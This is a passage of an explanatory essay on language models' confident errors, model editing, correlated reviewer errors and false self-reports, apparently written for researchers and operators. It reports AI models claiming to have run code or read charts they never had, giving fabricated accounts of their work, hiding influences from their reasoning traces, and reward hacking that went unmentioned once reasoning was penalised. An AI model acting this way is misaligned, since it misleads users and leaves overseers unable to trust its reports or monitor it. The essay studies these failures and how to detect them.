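Retrieval reduced confident errors about as much as other errors (64.7% and 67.9%). In Mistral 7B, it reduced confident errors more (72%, compared with 55% for other errors). These figures compare total errors before and after retrieval, so some of the remaining errors may be new ones that the retrieved passages introduced.

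Withholding Llama's answers unless another model agreed cut its confident errors by 41.0% and its other errors by 64.5%. This method also withheld about one in seven right answers, and it didn't correct any wrong ones. The reductions imply that at least one of the other models had made the same mistake in 59% of Llama's confident errors, compared with 35% of its other errors.

Retrieval did much worse in the tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues, correcting about 20% of persistent errors, probably because the retrieved text often lacked the answer. In Tran's tests on four models, adding a retrieved sentence without the answer made up to 70% of previously correct answers wrong. Methods that used no outside text also fixed few errors. Of 81 errors that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again, further re-asking fixed two, and neither starting a new conversation nor giving the model the option to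 abstain fixed any.

### Why a confident error is not a delusion

The share of errors called "delusions" varies as widely as mentioned earlier because it depends on how confidence is measured. For the same set of answers from Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues classed 20.8% of errors as delusions when they used the probability of the words in the answer. The share was 32.1% when they used agreement among repeated answers, 48.6% when they used the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and about 77% when they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If a delusion is a state of the model, these cannot all be good ways of counting delusions.

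A model can also be certain of a wrong answer even when it has the information to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) describe such cases and report that existing methods for reducing hallucinations work poorly on them. High certainty on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a settled false belief, and a tester still needs the rewordings described earlier.

Unlike clinical delusions, a model's confident errors need not resist evidence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, expected models to be harder to move from their wrong answers than from their right ones. Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite, adopting a contradicting statement on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

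In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models gave in to persuasion sooner when they were less confident at the start, but their initial confidence in the answers they abandoned still averaged 4.2 out of 5. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models become more confident in an answer because they chose it, but then give too much weight to advice against it. The same model can therefore be both overconfident and easy to persuade.

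A firm error can look like a delusion. In November 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection, and it accused him of trickery. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. A person with a delusion would have dismissed the search results too. On Lewis's form of charity, the model's mistake was reasonable, because everything it had read pointed to an earlier year and a stranger's word is weaker evidence than a page of search results.

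### When the model and the document disagree

A model that finds the right page may not use it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In one case, Enrique Lores had replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive in March 2026. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said that Chriss still had the job, citing an old article on PayPal's website. In a controlled comparison of several models, 6.4% of answers based only on search-result previews were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

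Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was put directly into its context. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

Walters and colleagues then tracked the names of footballers' old and new clubs through the layers of Qwen3 8B. When the model failed to answer with the new club, the new club had ranked above the old one in some earlier layers but fell below it in the final layers. So the page had influenced the model without changing its answer. However, the prompts also stated the old club, so the page was competing with that statement as well as with what the model remembered from training.

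Models seem rarely to recite a memorised fact when a document in their context contradicts it. *MemoReason* (2026) puts the rate at 1.0% to 3.2% on questions that required reasoning. Models more often defer too much to the document. Jeripity Venkata put a single false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the falsehood about 98 or 99% of the time. When Claude and GPT-5.5 had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, they adopted the falsehood about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time if the subject was well known. When told to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, all three models adopted the falsehood between 6% and 12% of the time.

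An operator can therefore choose how far a model defers to documents, but the same setting applies to good and bad ones. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly without documents. GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer about 20% of the time when its instructions ranked documents above its own knowledge, and about 8% of the time when they let it disagree. (These rates are far below Jeripity Venkata's, perhaps because the rest of the passage still fitted the right answer.)

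Zhou and colleagues tested the stricter instruction on two small models. It made the models replace correct answers with false ones more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. It did not clearly lead them to correct more errors, which would have been the obvious defence of it.

A better policy is to have the model report the disagreement. Few models do so unprompted. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five leading models false documents about health, psychology and economics, on questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. In a multiple-choice test that also used two older datasets, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two models with downloadable weights often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out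 of their reply to the user.

If the cake chatbot finds a cookbook, the most useful reply is something like "I would have said 450°F, but this book says 350°F." The reader can then check which temperature is right. An operator who logs such replies will also learn that the model has a false belief to correct.

### Changing the model itself

Since the error in case (a) is in the weights, a lasting correction has to change them. This may be fairly easy if the developers kept the weights from before the finetuning, because they can remove the false documents and repeat that stage. They can't do the same for an error from the original training, because it would be impractical to repeat a run on trillions of words to correct an oven temperature.

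Removing false statements from the training data doesn't always prevent confident errors. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 30,271 correct answers about fictional entities, and it still made 206 confident errors. The questions it got wrong had an average of 27 close neighbours each in the training data. These neighbours were similar questions that shared an answer, and they seem to have interfered with learning. After the researchers removed such neighbours and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7% of questions to 0.1%. But the filter they describe would also have removed the 206 questions. If the second test covered only the remaining questions, part of the improvement came from leaving out the hard ones. Training for longer on the full data also reduced confident errors.

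Model editing aims to change a single fact in a model without retraining it. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of what else to change in one's beliefs after learning something new. For example, if an edit lowers the baking temperature for a cake from 450°F to 350°F, the Celsius figure has to change from 232 to 177 and the code for the smart oven has to change too, but the temperature for pizza should stay the same.

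It is often unclear what else a model should believe after an edit. Suppose a model is edited to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. A person would ask who said so and on what evidence, but an edit is usually just a sentence with no source. Hase and colleagues add that if a model voices many characters, it is unclear whose belief the edit changes, which could be one reason edits fail to carry over from one context to another.

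To measure such failures exactly, they built an artificial world in which the right answer is always calculable. They took people and facts from the database Wikidata, made some facts depend on others, and trained a small model on sentences about the result. A person's job, for example, depends on where they studied:

P(job) = Σ P(job | school) · P(school)

The sum includes every school the person might have attended. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of one school's graduates become film producers and 10% of another's do. If the model is certain that someone attended the first school, and an edit lowers that probability to 5% and gives the second school the other 95%, the probability that she is a producer should fall from 80% to 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10%, or 13.5%.

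The edited model learned the new school every time. When the edit should also have changed the most probable answer to a related question, such as the person's job, the model gave the right new answer 1% of the time. The model had only 83 million weights and Hase and colleagues used one simple editing method, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a current model would do. But they point out that most editing tests replace a truth with a falsehood, and that earlier work found that easier than correcting a real mistake. Published success rates may therefore overstate how well editing repairs errors.

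Later editing methods handle some consequences of an edit better than others. *SUIT* (2025) compares three of them on 100 edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit, whose edits stayed shallow in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, always produced the new fact when the question used another name for the subject, but it got only 21.0% of the logical consequences right, such as who must now be whose sibling. The paper's new method, also called SUIT, got 25.7% right, and the older MEMIT got 18.8%.

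Some researchers now try to extend an edit to the facts connected to it. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out what else an edit implies, and *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to adjust edits so that they reach related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that changes related facts together. It scored 9.4% higher than the best earlier method on questions that combine several facts, and 15.8% higher on those with four steps. However, the experimenters supplied the other facts that had to change in each chain. A developer correcting the cake temperature would have to draw up that list, and any consequence they missed could stay wrong.

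### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Companies often use one model to check another, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, because they accepted mistakes that both models made.

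Adding more models may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

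Tan and colleagues' result was more encouraging, since a much larger model consistently repeated fewer than a tenth of a smaller model's self-consistent errors. Multiple-choice questions probably overstate how often models share errors, because they offer few wrong answers and one of them is often tempting. Even so, a second model's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

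Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much weaker. If two models accept false claims at the rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

F = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one model reviews another's claims, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues used truth probes to read models' judgments and found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. With those correlations, both models would accept 4.2% of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. A reviewer from the same family that accepted only 5% of false claims would lower the figure to 2.9%, so choosing a more accurate reviewer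 can help more than choosing one from a different family. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, choosing a different family made little difference, lowering the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, it raised the share slightly.

Another proposed check, which needs no answer key, is to give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "cakes bake above 400°F" and "cakes bake at 400°F or below". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But a model that firmly believes cakes bake at 450°F will accept the first statement and reject the second, so the check can't distinguish its consistent false belief from a true one.

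In case (a), reviewers should check the model's answers against a source that the false documents did not affect. A model without the extra finetuning might do, but a reliable cookbook would be better. For a higher-stakes claim, such as a drug dose, a qualified person should compare the answer with the original source.

### Testing the repair

Before testing whether a repair has corrected a false belief, testers should turn off search and remove any documents that could supply the answer. A chatbot that finds a cookbook may correctly answer 350°F even if its weights still encode the wrong temperature, so it can pass the test when the repair has failed.

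They should then try questions and tasks that the developers did not use in the repair. The model should give 177°C to someone who asks in Celsius, and program the smart oven correctly without a reminder. They also need to check facts that should not have changed, such as the temperature for pizza. *SUIT* reports two measures of this, on which AlphaEdit scored 100% and 59.7%, and MEMIT scored 7.4% and 22.0%.

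If the chatbot still writes 450°F into recipes after learning to answer 350°F, the developers have turned a firmly held false belief into a partly held one, which may be harder to notice. They should keep the test questions and use them again after the next round of training, in case the new collection of recipes includes the old documents with the wrong temperature.

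## Correcting and overseeing false reports about the model's own work

A chatbot can give a correct answer but misreport how it got it. For example, it might tell a customer that it checked three cookbooks and that they all list 350°F for a cake, when it opened none of them. The temperature is correct, so testing the chatbot's beliefs about baking won't reveal a problem, but the customer will trust the figure more than she should.

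Errors like this are the closest language models come to clinical confabulation, in which a patient sincerely describes events that never happened. But we can't assume that the chatbot is sincere. It may have a false belief about what it did, or it may have produced the sort of sentence that often accompanies a recipe, without believing it. It may also be lying to seem diligent.

If the chatbot believes that it checked the cookbooks, it should act on that belief later, for example by skipping an instruction to check them. If it has no belief about whether it checked them, the details of its report will probably change when someone asks about them, for example from three cookbooks to two. If it is lying, its reasoning trace or its activations should show it registered that it had opened none.

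### Code that never ran

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They talked to it themselves and had another language model play the user. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run programs. When one user asked for a random 512-bit prime number (about 150 digits), o3 gave a number and described how it said it had tested it. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake and then said the real prime was lost. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

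Saying that o3 believes it owns a laptop would help predict very little else that it does. Programmers often mention their laptops online, and the detail probably came from text like that. The claims about the prime number are harder to classify. The Transluce researchers point out that o3 writes a reasoning trace before each reply, and that the software removes earlier traces from the context. When a user asks how o3 found a number, the context contains the number but not the reasoning that produced it. Without that reasoning, o3 is more likely to invent an account, though it could still have said that it had no record.

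Training may explain why it didn't. OpenAI says in its 2025 safety report on GPT-5 that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. A model trained this way might describe a test it never ran because such descriptions have earned high rewards, whether or not it has a belief about the test.

### Charts that were missing

OpenAI also tested models on questions about scientific charts after removing all the charts, and o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time. In other tests, the browsing tool was broken or the coding task was impossible. The table shows how often OpenAI classed each model's responses as deceptive. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so small differences from the first two columns may reflect changes in the tests.

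| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart removed | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89%, depending on the answer format |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Coding task impossible | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images, disabled tools and impossible requirements, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. So the large improvements came on tests that closely resemble this training. On AbstentionBench, a more varied collection of unanswerable questions, the share the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

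The company defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. That definition doesn't require the model to believe anything or intend to mislead, so the percentages could include sincere errors and made-up accounts with no belief behind them, as well as lies. In the chart test for GPT-5.2, any attempt at an answer counted as deception.

The two figures for GPT-5.2 help to separate these possibilities. It answered 89% of the time when the prompt set a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", but 54% of the time when the format was looser. If it had falsely believed that it was looking at a chart, a looser format should have made little difference. So in many of the strict cases, it could probably have recognised that the chart was missing, but followed the format instead of saying so. This doesn't explain why it still answered 54% of the time with the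 looser format. A strict format also doesn't force a model to guess, since GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time in either format.

The coding figure for GPT-5.2 also needs a caveat. When the task didn't match the program it had been given, the model sometimes tried to write the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign. GPT-5.5's behavior in a more recent outside test is harder to excuse. The model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, according to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay generated with Claude.

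The essay argues that a model reporting on a file it never received isn't lying, because it has no belief about the file. But the model might still represent that no file arrived. In that case, "I have read your contract" could be a lie even though the model has no view about what the contract says.

### Explanations of the model's own reasoning

A model can also do a task correctly but misdescribe how it did it. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the total as near 92, while others computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

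A model that says it adds by carrying digits, when it actually uses another method, is unlikely to be lying, because nobody has shown that it represents its real method in a form it could report. It learned to add by being trained to predict text, and it learned to explain addition from people's explanations. Whether it has a false belief about itself is less clear. It may give the same explanation every time, but a better test of belief would be to ask which sums it is likely to get wrong. If it believed that it carried digits, it should expect trouble with sums that need a lot of carrying and check those more carefully.

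People do something similar. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with common-sense theories about what influences people, and that an onlooker with the same theories would give much the same explanation.

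The shoppers presumably believed what they said, so an invented reason can be sincere. We have less reason to assume that a model believes what it says about itself, but the comparison suggests testing whether its account is any better than an outsider's guess.

Psychologists have also argued that people report their thinking more accurately during a task than afterwards. A model writes its reasoning trace before answering, but the trace can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. An omission is different from a false statement, but it would still mislead a reader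 who took the trace as a full explanation.

### Whether models can report their internal states

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. The researchers trained both models to predict the first model's responses to various prompts, using the same records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better, even though the second was sometimes more capable. It therefore seems to have had some information about itself that wasn't in the records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, such as predicting features of a long story.

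Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested something closer to introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations that corresponded to a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one when he had added nothing, so these successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

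Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report can be partly true and partly invented. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. It usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Its answer therefore seems to have depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text. But the reason was invented, because the model had never chosen the word.

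A model's statements about itself can carry some information, but they are too unreliable to accept without checking. Success at noticing an injected concept is also little evidence of whether the same model can explain how it adds numbers.

### Why asking the model again is weak evidence

A tester can ask about an ordinary fact neutrally in a new conversation, which is how Ren and colleagues separated lies from mistakes. That method doesn't work for "Did you open the file?", because a new conversation has no file and no record of the earlier conversation. The tester has to ask in the conversation where the model made the claim.

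When a user questions a claim in the same conversation, the model still has that claim in its context, and the most natural continuation is often to stand by it. If the software has deleted the model's reasoning, the model may have no other record of what it did. o3 gave more and more detail about its prime number as the user pressed it, but none of that detail was evidence that it had run a test.

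An admission isn't much better, because models also apologise for mistakes they haven't made. A tester who wants to use admissions as evidence should also accuse the model of not running a program that it did run, and check whether it apologises as readily.

### Records, quotations and files that arrived

It is better to check what the system did. When a model runs a program or opens a page, it sends a command to other software, which can record the command, the time and the result. The record has to come from that software, because a summary written by the model could contain the same made-up claim. A reviewer should also read the result, because a model can run a test, receive a failing result and report that the test passed.

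The system should check uploaded files before the model sees the request. Hetzscholdt lists several ways an upload can fail without warning. A scanned document may contain pictures of pages but no readable text, a link may lead to a login page, or the software may cut off a long file. The model then receives little or nothing, along with an instruction to summarise it. The system can count the pages and words that arrived and show the user the result. If the count is zero, it should tell the user instead of asking the model for a summary.

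A user who can't see such a count can ask for exact quotations and search for them in the original. Software can also run this check and reject any answer whose quotations don't match. One quotation should come from the last page, in case the end of the file is missing. Checking quotations works poorly for famous documents, because the model may have memorised them. An operator can instead add a random code to a test copy of the file and ask the model to repeat it. If the model repeats the code, the text reached it, but the summary may still be inaccurate.

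Tool records don't show how a model added two numbers or why it preferred one answer, but testers can change the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. If a chatbot says it recommended 350°F because of a cookbook in its context, testers can remove the cookbook or change the temperature in it. If the recommendation stays the same, the cookbook probably wasn't the reason.

A reasoning trace can sometimes expose a lie about the model's own work too, for example if it includes "the tool failed, but I'll give a plausible figure". OpenAI used a monitor to check traces from a sample of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On a labelled set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If those rates also held in ordinary use, the monitor would flag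 210 of every 10,000 GPT-5 responses, about 170 of them correctly, and miss about 32 other deceptive responses. It would do worse on any model that left such admissions out of its trace.

### When training changes only the report

A developer who finds confessions of cheating in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise them. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google did this by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking was also applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases.

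*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop and might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

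In a comparable run after Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which may have grown as the model learned what earned a high score. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

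Training a model's reports about itself can therefore change the reports without improving its conduct, which may even get worse. Being able to train reports separately can be useful when the reward favours accuracy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method in which a model gives its answer and then writes a separate report on any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The training rewards that report only for honesty, and reporting misbehaviour doesn't lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without reporting it in 4.4% of cases on average. The method doesn't stop the misbehaviour, and it can't make a model report something it hasn't registered, such as how it actually adds numbers.

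A fall in the number of bad reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The monitors could also see the model's actions, so much of the improvement may be real, but some of it could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

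Developers can reduce this uncertainty by rewarding a model's reports only where they have an independent record to compare them with. When OpenAI removed a chart, its graders knew it was missing and could reward the model for saying so. Graders can likewise use the search log to check the chatbot's reports about cookbooks. They should reward "I didn't check a cookbook" when the log is empty and "I checked three" when it shows three. They should also test the finished model on tasks where it has no indication that anyone is keeping a log.
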